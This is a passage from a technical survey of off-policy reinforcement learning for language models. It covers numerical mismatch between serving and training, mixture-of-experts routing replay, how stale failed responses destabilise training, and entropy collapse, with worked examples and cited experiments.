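*Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that limiting the two factors separately can discard updates that are acceptable overall. Its method uses the full ratio and adds small amounts of learned random noise inside the model during training to make its probabilities less sensitive to numerical differences. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 37.9%, against 36.4% for the best alternative. Ordinary GRPO became unstable late in the same experiment.

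### Numerical precision

Low precision is a major source of the mismatch. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format cannot represent 2.5 and rounds it down to 2. Rounding errors are much smaller in formats with more bits, but a model performs billions of such additions.

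Many systems train in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but coarse steps. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, compared with 0.001 in FP16, the alternative 16-bit format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends switching to FP16. FP16's narrower range can round small gradients to zero, so the training program multiplies the loss by a large number before calculating the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same number before the update. Standard training software already includes this step.

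### Models that route tokens to experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This routing makes both factors less predictable. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to one expert in the serving program and to the other in the training program, so the token passes through different weights. An update can also change which experts the router selects.

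Yu and colleagues measured the differences between the two programs in an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model. The differences in the ordinary model were consistent with rounding error. Most were also tiny in the mixture-of-experts model, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the programs selected different experts in more layers.

A disagreement of a given size has less effect on the ratio if the model is confident. The relationship is

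ratio = p + (1 − p)e^d,

where p is the training program's probability for the token and d is the difference in log-odds between the programs. With d = 1, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.5 for one with p = 0.1. A fixed limit on the ratio therefore mostly affects tokens that the model is unsure about, even if the numerical error is no larger there. The paper's own method uses a limit of 1 + λ(1 − p) instead, where λ is a constant, and it achieved the best average accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models tested.

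Another remedy, routing replay, makes the training program use a recorded choice of experts instead of choosing again. The Qwen team compares two versions. Vanilla routing replay, or R2, records the training program's choices before the first update on a batch and reuses them for the later updates, which reduces the effect of staleness. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced the other version, rollout routing replay, or R3. It reuses the serving program's choices, which reduces the effects of both staleness and the numerical mismatch between the two programs.

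However, replay biases the target, because the update improves the model with the recorded experts fixed, but the model will select its own experts when it next generates text. R3 can alter every update, while R2 leaves the first update on each batch unchanged because its recorded choices are the ones the training program would have made anyway.

### The Qwen team's experiments

The Qwen team tested these methods on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. The training set had 4,096 mathematics problems, and each update used 64 prompts with 16 responses each, of up to 32,768 tokens per response. The team deliberately created a large difference in precision by using 8-bit numbers in the serving program and BF16 in the training program. The basic method multiplied each token's contribution by the full ratio, capped at 5. Clipping depended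 only on the staleness factor, with limits of 0.8 and 1.27.

In the on-policy runs, with one update per batch, the basic method was the most stable and scored highest. Without the ratios that correct for the mismatch, training collapsed quickly and entropy dropped sharply. Dividing each response's contribution by its length kept training stable but lowered the final score. R3 partly reduced the mismatch, but it didn't improve the results or prevent the collapse when the ratios were missing.

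The off-policy runs split each batch into two, four or eight parts, with one update per part. The best method changed:

| Updates per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Training collapsed early without both clipping and replay; R2 did better than R3 |
| 4 | Training collapsed early without both clipping and replay; R3 did better than R2 |
| 8 | R3 did better; R2 could not keep training stable |

The team suggests that R3's bias outweighs its benefits when the responses are nearly fresh, but not when more updates separate the policies. This fits the results, although the experiments didn't measure the bias directly. Once training was stable, the on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores.

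The on-policy result contradicts the original R3 paper, which found that replay improved performance. The Qwen team notes that the R3 experiments lasted at most 180 steps and used BF16 for serving, so training had less time to fail and the mismatch was smaller.

### Proximal KL and responses up to 63 updates old

Token-level importance ratios didn't prevent collapse when Bai and colleagues let the responses become much older. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, updating the model once per batch of 256 responses but copying the new weights to the serving program only every 64 updates. All four methods they compared used these ratios.

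Plain policy gradient without clipping collapsed on the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. CISPO, which caps each token's importance weight at 5 but never removes a token from the update, collapsed on both of those and on the smallest model. GRPO with clipping avoided these collapses. Importance weights correct for a different policy having chosen the token, but they don't stop the current policy from moving further away from that policy. Clipping removes some of the updates that would move it further.

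The paper's own method, Proximal KL, replaces clipping with a penalty on movement. The advantage of token i becomes

A_i = A − β Σ log(π(y_j) / π_ref(y_j)),

where the sum runs from token i to the end of the response and each probability depends on the text before that token. As in OAPL, the reference model is a recent copy of the current one, so the penalty doesn't tie the model to its starting point. The training program replaced the copy every 16 updates in these runs. The sum includes later tokens because an early choice affects which text follows, and so affects the later penalties too.

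Bai and colleagues prove that token ratios do not change the optimum of this penalised objective, even if the responses come from a mixture of old policies. At the optimum, the reward minus the remaining penalty is the same for every continuation of a given text, just as the three responses in the earlier example all had a penalised reward of 0.687. No next token is then better than any other, and the ratio makes the average update at that position zero. Any baseline that depends only on the preceding text works with token ratios, whereas the update without ratios in that example required exactly the right one.

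The proof assumes that the logged outputs cover all possible responses and that the model can adjust every token probability independently. The practical method also departs from the proof by limiting each logarithm to between −0.05 and 0.05, so with β = 0.3, one token can change the advantage by at most 0.015.

Proximal KL remained stable at all four sizes. With Proximal KL, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates, compared with about 640 with GRPO. In a separate set of seven off-policy comparisons, Proximal KL had higher average accuracy on eight benchmarks than GRPO every time, by up to 2.58 percentage points. The two methods performed about equally well on fresh responses. The 64-update experiment also used 8-bit serving and BF16 training, so staleness may not have been the only cause of the collapses.

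### Does mismatch cause collapse?

Researchers agree that numerical mismatch often rises when training collapses, but disagree about why. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that the mismatch is part of a wider optimisation problem, mainly because lowering the learning rate suppressed it. They also found that their learning-rate schedule prevented collapse in both BF16 and FP16, while switching from BF16 to FP16 alone did not. Of the ratio corrections they tried, only truncated token ratios kept training stable. Most of the others delayed the collapse but made it more complete.

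Experiments that remove the mismatch, however, suggest that it helps cause the collapse. In the zero-mismatch study, exact agreement was the only difference between a 30-billion-parameter run that collapsed and one that kept improving. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) reports a similar result with Unimatch, another exact-match system. The matched and ordinary runs scored almost the same up to step 120. The ordinary run later collapsed, and truncated token ratios delayed this by only 20 steps, while the matched run improved for all 300 steps. In both failed runs, the mismatch rose 12 to 28 steps before the score or the gradient norm changed. This order alone does not prove causation, but it is hard to explain if the mismatch is only a by-product of the collapse.

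Marek and Ryabinin deliberately created a mismatch by adding a random offset to the serving program's copy of the weights and keeping it the same throughout training. The methods that collapsed did so earlier when the offset was larger. One failed at about step 160 with the smallest offset, step 80 with the middle one and step 20 with the largest. The researchers set the offset in advance, so unstable training cannot have caused it.

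They also explain how a small mismatch can build up. Suppose that every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The training program gives a certain token a probability of 50%, but the serving program gives it 51%. If each logit can be adjusted separately, the average update raises the token's logit by η(0.51 − 0.50) = 0.01η, which moves the training program's policy towards the serving program's. If the serving program's probabilities stayed fixed, the gap would close and the movement would stop. But the serving program receives the new weights and again gives the token a slightly higher probability than the training program does, so the next update moves the model further in the same direction.

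Subtracting the average reward for each prompt reduces this drift but doesn't remove it, because some partly written responses are still more likely than average to succeed. Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, instead subtracts the average token gradient under the serving program, which makes the drift zero whatever the reward. It doesn't remove the mismatch itself, but with the largest weight offset, only runs that used it remained stable.

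Score centering also helped on a 30-billion-parameter model served at very low precision. The model reached 30% training accuracy with score centering, 12% with truncated token ratios and less than 5% with every other method. With ordinary 8-bit serving, however, even the uncorrected policy gradient was stable for 800 steps. The Qwen team's uncorrected run collapsed quickly at the same precision, but it allowed much longer responses, so errors may have accumulated over more tokens.

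Clipping did not solve the numerical problem. In a smaller model, PPO-style clipping worked when the serving program received new weights only every 64 steps, but failed with 8-bit serving or the artificial offset. Li and Liu (2025) similarly argue from theory that the bias of token-level correction is tolerable when it comes only from policy updates, which clipping can limit, but not when large numerical differences add to it.

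The combined evidence shows that mismatch can cause collapse and that training can increase the mismatch. The results of Zhang, Li and colleagues are compatible with this. Smaller steps slow the drift because each step's contribution is proportional to η. FP16 reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it.

Exact agreement also slows training less than it used to. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, a set of partial fixes made each step 35–47% slower and still left 27–56% of the numerical difference, while Unimatch removed all of it without slowing the steps. But numerical agreement does not keep responses from becoming stale. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which serving and training share one set of weights and the same choice of experts, and its responses still become stale whenever an update happens before training uses them.

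## Why failed responses in old logs can destabilise training

A failed response in an old log can keep its full effect on training however unlikely the model becomes to repeat it, and it reappears on every pass through the log. A successful response has less and less effect as the model learns it, because its probability cannot rise above 1. On-policy training avoids the problem with failures because responses the model no longer gives stop appearing in new batches.

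### A log with one success and one failure

Suppose that a fixed log holds two responses to a prompt equally often, a success with a reward of +1 and a failure with a reward of −1, and that the model can give no other response. Let π be the current probability of the success, and let d be its logit minus the failure's logit. Without importance ratios, training maximises the logged average of reward times log-probability:

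½ log π − ½ log(1 − π) = ½ d.

The slope with respect to d is 0.5, whatever the model has already learned. In on-policy training, the expected reward is π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1, and its slope is 2π(1 − π). That slope is also 0.5 when the model splits its probability evenly, but it falls to 0.02 when π reaches 99% and keeps shrinking towards zero as π approaches 100%.

Each update raises the success's logit by η times the slope and lowers the failure's logit by the same amount. Starting from an even split with η = 0.01, the failure's probability falls as follows:

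| Updates | Fixed log, no correction | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0026 |

The constant slope is the sum of two parts that change in opposite directions. The success contributes ½(1 − π) and the failure contributes ½π. At π = 99%, these are 0.005 and 0.495, so nearly all of the slope comes from the failed response, which the model now gives only 1% of the time.

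When each response has its own logit, lowering a failed response's logit further than necessary does no harm. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so updates that never shrink also keep changing its answers to other prompts.

### Where the probability goes

The log usually contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. If a log's rewards average r̄ and the baseline is b, one average update changes the logit of an unlogged response k by

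−η (r̄ − b) π_k.

In the example above, both r̄ and b are zero, so the logit of a third, unlogged response would not change. If the baseline is above the log's average reward, the logits of unlogged responses rise, and those of the most likely ones rise fastest.

The extreme case is a log that contains only failures. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, garbled text 30% of the time and the correct answer 20% of the time, but the log holds only the wrong answer, with a reward of −1 and no baseline. With learning rate η, the first update changes the three logits by −0.5η, +0.3η and +0.2η, so the logit for garbled text rises most. The gap between it and the logit for the correct answer grows with every update. After 1,000 updates with η = 0.01, the correct answer has a probability below 0.1% and the model produces garbled text almost every time.

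On-policy training would sample the garbled text and penalise it. If the garbled text also earned −1 and the correct answer earned +1, the average on-policy update would lower the logits of the two bad outputs by 0.2η and 0.12η and raise the correct answer's by 0.32η. The fixed log records only that one answer was bad, so training on it shifts probability towards whichever other outputs the model already favoured.

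Many systems use the average reward for each prompt as the baseline, so a prompt whose responses all fail produces no update. Failures can still destabilise training with a fixed baseline, or with any other weighting that gives them more total weight than successes.

### Attraction and repulsion

Le Roux and colleagues derive a general version of these examples. Let R⁺ be the average positive reward in the log, counting failures as zero, and let μ⁺ be the distribution of logged successes, weighted by their rewards. Define R⁻ and μ⁻ in the same way for failures, using the size of each negative reward. The average update without importance ratios then minimises

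L = C + R⁺ KL(μ⁺‖π) − R⁻ KL(μ⁻‖π) − b KL(μ‖π),

where C does not depend on the current policy. To derive this, split the logged average of −(R − b) log π into successes, failures and the baseline. Each part has the form −Σ P log π for some distribution P, and this equals KL(P‖π) plus the entropy of P, which training cannot change.

The first KL term pulls the policy towards the logged successes and cannot fall below zero. The second pushes the policy away from the logged failures. Its KL divergence goes to infinity as the probability of any logged failure goes to zero, so training can always reduce L further by making a failure less likely.

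The last term is why the baseline matters off-policy. A negative baseline pulls the policy towards everything in the log, and a positive one pushes it away. When π = μ, the KL divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the baseline has no average effect, as in the earlier on-policy derivation. The effect appears as soon as π moves away from μ.

A low enough baseline stops training from pushing down the probability of failed responses without limit, but Le Roux and colleagues point out that this generally means lowering the baseline to the worst reward in the log. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of −1 gives successes an advantage of 2 and failures an advantage of 0. Training is then stable, but the model only imitates the successes and learns nothing from the failures.

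### Letting the weight on failures fade

As a remedy, Le Roux and colleagues propose Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which gives successes their full weight and weights each failure by its whole-response importance ratio π/μ, capped at 1. A failure's weight therefore shrinks as the model becomes less likely to give that response. The cap also prevents a few failures with very large ratios from dominating a batch.

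In the two-response example, the slopes with respect to d are:

| Probability of the success | No correction | On-policy | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

Once the model has learned a successful response, TOPR's updates shrink, as on-policy updates do. But if the response is still unlikely, the model learns it much faster with TOPR, because the weight on a success doesn't depend on its current probability. TOPR therefore doesn't follow the true gradient, even on average. Le Roux and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for speed and stability. They prove that the objective has an upper limit only if the weight on failures can fall to zero. With any fixed minimum weight, however small, training can again push the model away from failures without limit.

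"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" tests its method, TOPR, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem and then trained on this log for one pass, with rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline and no KL penalty. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved accuracy at first, then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's solutions lacked the phrase that introduces the final answer, which fits the earlier example of probability moving to garbled text. PPO made little progress because clipping soon removed most of the data. TOPR kept improving and produced far fewer invalid solutions.

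Full importance ratios with no upper limit worked as well as TOPR in this setting, where only about a third of the logged solutions were failures. Le Roux and colleagues then made the test harder by using a log with 60% failures and a much looser limit on gradient length. TOPR still improved on the starting model, but full ratios made it worse, raising its share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%.

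### Lowering the baseline

Changing the baseline is simpler than calculating a ratio for every failure. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study how far this can go. Their method, AsymRE, uses no importance ratios and sets the baseline slightly below the log's average reward. With separate logits, the average update to response y is

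Δz_y = η [μ(y)(R(y) − b) − (r̄ − b) π(y)].

The first part is constant. The second pushes a response's logit down harder as the response becomes more likely, but only if the baseline b is below the average reward r̄. If b = r̄, the second part is zero and every logit moves at a constant speed forever, as in the two-response log.

Arnal and colleagues prove that the policy's behaviour changes abruptly at this threshold. Below it, the policy settles on a distribution that can include several good responses:

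π*(y) = max(0, μ(y)(R(y) − b) − τ) / (r̄ − b),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. At the threshold, all the probability goes to the response with the largest μ(y)(R(y) − b), or is shared if several tie. This need not be the best response, because a mediocre response can win by appearing often in the log.

Suppose that 60% of the logged responses are a decent answer with a reward of 0.7, 10% are an excellent answer with a reward of 1, and 30% are a useless answer with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.52, and training on this log leads to the following policies:

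| Baseline | Decent answer | Excellent answer | Useless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.52 (the average) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All three policies earn more than the one that produced the log. But with a baseline of 0.52, the excellent answer disappears, and collecting a new log cannot bring it back. With a baseline of 0, each round of training and collecting a new log multiplies the odds of the excellent answer over the decent one by 1/0.7, so the excellent answer becomes the most common after six rounds. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives another example with three options, which shows that uncorrected training can settle on the wrong one.

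Arnal and colleagues also looked for the threshold in a language model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH competition problems, with rewards of +1 and −1, and collected a new log every 250 updates. All seven runs that used the average reward of eight responses as the baseline eventually collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower remained stable. Raising the baseline above the average made the collapse happen sooner, and lowering it well below the average slowed learning.

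Arnal and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of variety, because a model needs to keep several kinds of answer available to handle many different problems. The mathematics of separate logits doesn't fully explain why such a small shift is enough. In the two-response log, a baseline of −0.1 reduces the final slope only from 0.5 to 0.45, so the failed response's logit still falls indefinitely. However, the shift also makes the logits of unlogged responses fall slightly instead of staying constant. This small but steady pull towards logged text may keep a language model from generating text that nobody has scored.

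Keeping the baseline below the threshold does not guarantee stability either. In the GSM8K experiment, about two-thirds of the solutions were correct, so the log's average reward was about 0.33, above the baseline of 0, but uncorrected REINFORCE still collapsed. One possible reason is that the threshold applies to each prompt separately, and most of the logged solutions to the hardest problems would have been failures.

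### A shifted baseline as pessimism

Cao and colleagues also explain the shift as added imitation of the log. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ to every advantage, so the update for each logged response gains the term δ∇log π. This term is the ordinary imitation gradient for that response, scaled by δ.

Cao and colleagues connect this to pessimism, a standard principle for learning from a fixed log. A pessimistic learner estimates rewards cautiously for responses that the log rarely contains, because it could easily overestimate them. They prove that, under certain conditions, training with the shifted baseline is equivalent to a game against an opponent. The opponent chooses a reward function that fits the logged rewards but makes the new policy look as bad as possible compared with the logging policy. Training chooses the policy that does best against this opponent. If the log barely covers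 a response, the opponent can assign it a low reward.

The log therefore no longer has to cover every policy the model might become. The trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the log covers well, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of logged prompts.

The proof applies to a version of AsymRE with a KL penalty, which the experiments by Arnal and colleagues did not use. In the proof, the shift also shrinks as the log grows, while the experiments kept it at 0.1. The result explains why a shift can help but does not establish that 0.1 is the right size. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) applies the same idea to OAPL, the method that trains without multiplying by ratios. It attributes the success of such methods to implicit pessimism. Its modified version of OAPL preserved entropy more reliably and avoided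 the collapses that the original suffered on very old responses.

### How failures pull down correct responses

Training against failed responses can destabilise the model by moving probability to responses outside the log. It can also make correct responses in the same batch less likely, because the model uses the same weights for all responses, and an update that lowers the probability of one can lower the probability of similar ones.

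Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how a single GRPO update changes the log-probability of correct answers. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight answers, made one update, recorded the change, and restored the original weights before the next question. Some correct answers barely gained probability, and others lost it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct answers lost probability on a substantial share of the questions. When the researchers removed the failed answers from the update, the correct answers generally gained much more probability.

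GRPO gives every token of a failed response the same negative advantage, so it penalises the correct steps along with the mistake. If the model's internal representations of the failed response and a correct one are similar, the penalty carries over to the correct one. This effect is called lazy likelihood displacement. The worst cases came from failures that were nearly right, such as a solution with one mistake near the end or a correct answer in the wrong format.

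These were fresh responses, so displacement can happen without an old log. But on-policy training can stop sampling a failure once it becomes rare, whereas training on a fixed log without correction keeps applying the same penalty.

### A collapse in search agents

In models that use a search engine, displacement can build up over a whole run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. All four model variants collapsed within 300 steps. The paper divides the course of such a collapse into three phases:

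1. **Stagnation.** The reward rises, but the probability of correct responses stays nearly constant.
2. **Steady decay.** From about step 60 to step 120 in the run they examine most closely, the probability of correct responses slowly falls. The reward is still rising and the gradient norm looks normal.
3. **Acceleration.** After about step 120, the probability drops sharply, the gradient norm surges and the reward falls.

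The decline reinforces itself. As the model becomes less confident, its responses contain more low-probability tokens. Penalising a low-probability token produces a larger gradient than penalising a high-probability one, so failed responses have more influence on the next update and reduce confidence further. When the researchers repeated the one-question test at steps 120 to 140, correct responses lost probability on more than half of the questions.

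Search makes the problem worse because failed responses often begin well. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of the failed responses retrieved the same documents as a correct response. The model had therefore learned to search well, but training still penalised its good searches when the final answer was wrong. The probability of the first search fell faster than that of the next step, and the model eventually produced nonsense instead of search queries. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also reports that penalised responses contained many probably correct steps, and that negative advantages persistently outweighed positive ones as the models' language broke down.

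To test the explanation, the agent-search researchers added a penalty that applies only when a step loses probability in a response with non-negative advantage. With a weight of 0.2, the penalty prevented the collapse in all four variants. A weight of 0.01 only delayed it, from about step 200 to step 220. The 7-billion-parameter base model's average score across seven benchmarks rose to 0.480, from a best of 0.350 before the collapse. This is good evidence that the falling probabilities help cause the collapse, but it is not conclusive, because the penalty also limits how far the policy can move, which might have helped for other reasons.

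### Failures that the model has already abandoned

Penalising a failed response can correct a current mistake if the model still gives that response often, but the benefit of further penalties is less clear once the model has almost stopped giving it. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, call such failures remote and measure remoteness as −log π, where π is the probability the model assigns to the response. They prove that repeatedly training on a failure makes it more remote without weakening its effect on the next update. For a response with its own logit, the push on that logit is proportional to 1 − π, which grows from 0.5 when π is 50% to almost 1 when π is 0.1%.

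One experiment tested which failures cause the damage, using an artificial task where the policy samples a number from a bell curve. Removing the failures that were still likely under the policy hardly changed how often training collapsed, while removing the unlikely ones, or capping their effect, prevented every collapse. The result may exaggerate the danger for language models, because the gradient from a failure grows without limit as the bell curve moves away from it, but levels off in a softmax policy like a language model's.

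DRPO gives a failed response full weight until its probability falls below a threshold, then multiplies the weight by a power of that probability. The probability of a repeatedly penalised response then falls as a power of 1/t after t updates, instead of exponentially. TOPR works similarly, but compares the current probability with the one in the log. On Countdown puzzles with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, DRPO solved 15.7% of the problems within eight attempts, compared with 14.4% for both AsymRE and a variant of TOPR. This is weak evidence that DRPO is better, because the gap is small and the TOPR variant did not use the logging policy's actual probabilities.

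There is more direct evidence for language models in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* by Tian, Xie and Wei (2026). They trained models for 4,096 updates using only four logs, each for 1,024 updates in a row. (They call their method μ-GRPO, where μ is the number of updates per log, not the logging policy.)

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 kept training stable, but it removed more and more tokens as the log aged, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first, but training then collapsed. The wider range did better before the collapse, so the old responses were still useful.

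With the wider range, clipping no longer removes a failed response's token when its ratio falls below 0.8. The token keeps contributing with a weight equal to its ratio, so its penalty shrinks as it becomes less likely. Training still collapsed in experiments by Tian and colleagues, who tried removing different parts of failed responses in which some token's ratio had fallen below 10⁻⁴. Removing only the tokens with ratios that low did not prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens after the first of them did.

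Failed responses in old logs can show the bias of token-level correction in an extreme form. Suppose a failed response has 600 tokens, and the ratio of the current model's probability to the logging model's is 10⁻⁴ for the 100th token and near 1 for all the others. The exact correction would give the entire response a weight of about 1/10,000, because the current model would almost never write that opening. Token-level correction still gives the last 500 tokens nearly full weight, so training keeps penalising the model for text it would almost never reach. TOPR avoids this by using the ratio of the whole response.

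By default, μ-GRPO skips a failed response altogether once any of its tokens has a ratio below 10⁻⁴, and otherwise uses the wide clipping range. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Standard GRPO, 4 updates per log | Standard GRPO, 1,024 updates per log | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
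| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |

Training took about two-thirds as long as standard GRPO with four updates per log. The accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks, so they do not show any decline late in training. A log is also useful for only a limited number of updates. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy fell from 48.0% with four logs to 45.7% when a single log was used for all 4,096 updates.

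### What discarding failures costs

Training only on successes is stable, but the model learns less. In the mathematics experiments on displacement, removing all failures from GRPO lowered average performance by 1.3%, even though it made the correct training answers more likely. The likelihood of some correct answers rose more when failures were included. Results improved on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters when the failures were kept and the penalty was reduced only on the tokens that did most to make correct answers less likely.

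The loss in accuracy was larger in the GSM8K experiments, where training on successes alone was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than TOPR on the full log. Most of TOPR's advantage came from problems that the model had rarely or never solved. Training on failures can make a common mistake less likely even if the log contains no correct answer, whereas successes are available only for problems that the model can already solve at least occasionally.

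Huo and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how strongly failures counted in their artificial tasks. Moderate weight on failures raised the reward on new cases above what successes alone achieved, and heavy weight led to collapse. They had built the tasks so that the best action lay beyond the logged successes, in the direction away from the failures, so the benefit shows only that failures can help. *EAPO* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in open-ended question answering. Training on only successes or only failures hurt performance. More weight on successes pushed entropy towards collapse and shortened the responses, while more weight on failures kept entropy up but eventually made training less stable.

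The best balance between successes and failures depends on whether the training method reduces the weight on failures over time. Le Roux and colleagues found that TOPR worked best when successes made up only 10–20% of the effective training data. In a log split evenly between successes (reward +1) and failures (reward −1), reaching 10% requires a baseline of +0.8, far above the average reward of 0. Arnal and colleagues recommend a baseline slightly below the average for their method, AsymRE. The two recommendations are compatible because AsymRE never reduces the weight on an old failure, so it has to give all failures less weight from the start.

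TOPR can therefore use logs that are mostly failures. In one experiment, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen failures. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they chose solutions at random. The same approach worked less well in the early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where the model produced too few correct solutions to discard any.

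## How repeated sampling narrows a model's responses

Training on fresh responses avoids the problems caused by old failures, but it has its own feedback loop. The model learns only from the responses it samples, and it then samples the rewarded ones more often. Even if every reward is correct and every update follows the true gradient, this loop can concentrate the model's probability on one of several equally good answers.

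### Two equally correct answers

Suppose a model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.3, another correct answer B with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward r̄ is 0.5. The expected change to each logit, ηπ(r − r̄), is then +0.15η for A, +0.10η for B and −0.25η for the wrong answer. A and B earn the same reward, but the gap between their logits grows by 0.05η because the model samples A more often, so training reinforces it more often.

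For very small steps along the exact gradient, the logits of A and B always change in the ratio π_A/π_B. It follows that exp(−z_A) − exp(−z_B) stays constant, and since the sum of the logits is constant too, these two facts determine the whole path:

| Accuracy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Odds of A over B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 67% | 42% | 25% | 1.7 | 1.08 |
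| 90% | 62% | 28% | 2.2 | 0.88 |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 | 0.51 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 12.8 | 0.27 |

B's probability rises at first because both correct answers, A and B, gain probability as the wrong answer loses it. B's probability later falls by more than half, while accuracy rises by less than one percentage point. The expected reward is the same however probability is split between A and B, so its gradient does not restore B's share.

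If responses A and B are both correct, the gap between their logits grows by η(1 − r̄)(π_A − π_B) per update, where η is the learning rate, r̄ is the model's accuracy, and π_A and π_B are the responses' probabilities. The narrowing therefore slows as accuracy approaches 100%. GRPO reduces this slowdown by dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, which is about 0.1 at 99% accuracy, so the updates are about ten times as large.

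### Sampling noise breaks ties

If A and B both start at 0.25, the expected gap between them doesn't change. But a single sample of A widens it by 0.5η, which makes A slightly more likely than B, and from then on the systematic effect favours A. Larger batches reduce the imbalance without removing it. If nine correct samples fall on three equally likely answers, they split three-three-three only 8.5% of the time. (Noise can narrow a model with no reward at all, which matters when developers reuse model outputs as training text.)

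In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) tested both effects in a setting small enough to observe every probability. They used GRPO for 300 steps to train a policy that chose among 20 tokens, three of which were correct. The correct tokens started with probabilities in the ratio 1:1:1, 1.5:1.2:1 or 4:2:1, with five runs for each ratio.

The token that began with the highest probability came to dominate in all five runs from each unequal start. The entropy among the correct tokens ended at 16% of its maximum after the 4:2:1 start, about the same as for a 96-to-4 split between two tokens, and at 32% after the milder start. From the equal start, the policy still collapsed onto one token in every run, with one token dominating in three runs and each of the other two in one. The total probability of a correct token stayed high throughout, so a developer watching only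 the reward would not have noticed the collapse.

Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, where K is the number of responses sampled per prompt. With K = 16, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 1.6% of batches. The term "irreversible" is slightly too strong, because the probability never reaches zero and updates on other prompts may raise it again through coupling. But this distinction makes little practical difference in a run that visits each prompt only a few times.

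### Entropy and covariance

Entropy is the usual measure of this narrowing. With separate logits, a small update changes each probability by π_a(Δz_a − Δz̄), where Δz̄ is the average logit change under the policy. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz) = −η Cov(log π, πA),

where A is now the advantage and the second step uses the expected policy-gradient update. Entropy falls if the likelier responses tend to have above-average rewards, and rises if they tend to be worse than average. In the example it rises at first, because the wrong answer is the most likely single response, and falls once the first correct answer dominates. The odds between the two correct answers widen the whole time, so steady entropy is no proof that a model is keeping its alternatives.

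Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, established this account for language models. They found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains why entropy kept falling, and that it matched the measured change in entropy. They trained eleven models from four families without a KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, Cui and colleagues had already seen entropy fall by 73% and performance make 76% of its eventual gain. The curve

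R = −a exp(H) + b

fitted the relation between entropy H and performance R, where a and b are constants for each model and task. They concluded that a model buys performance with entropy, and that performance reaches a ceiling of b − a when the entropy runs out.

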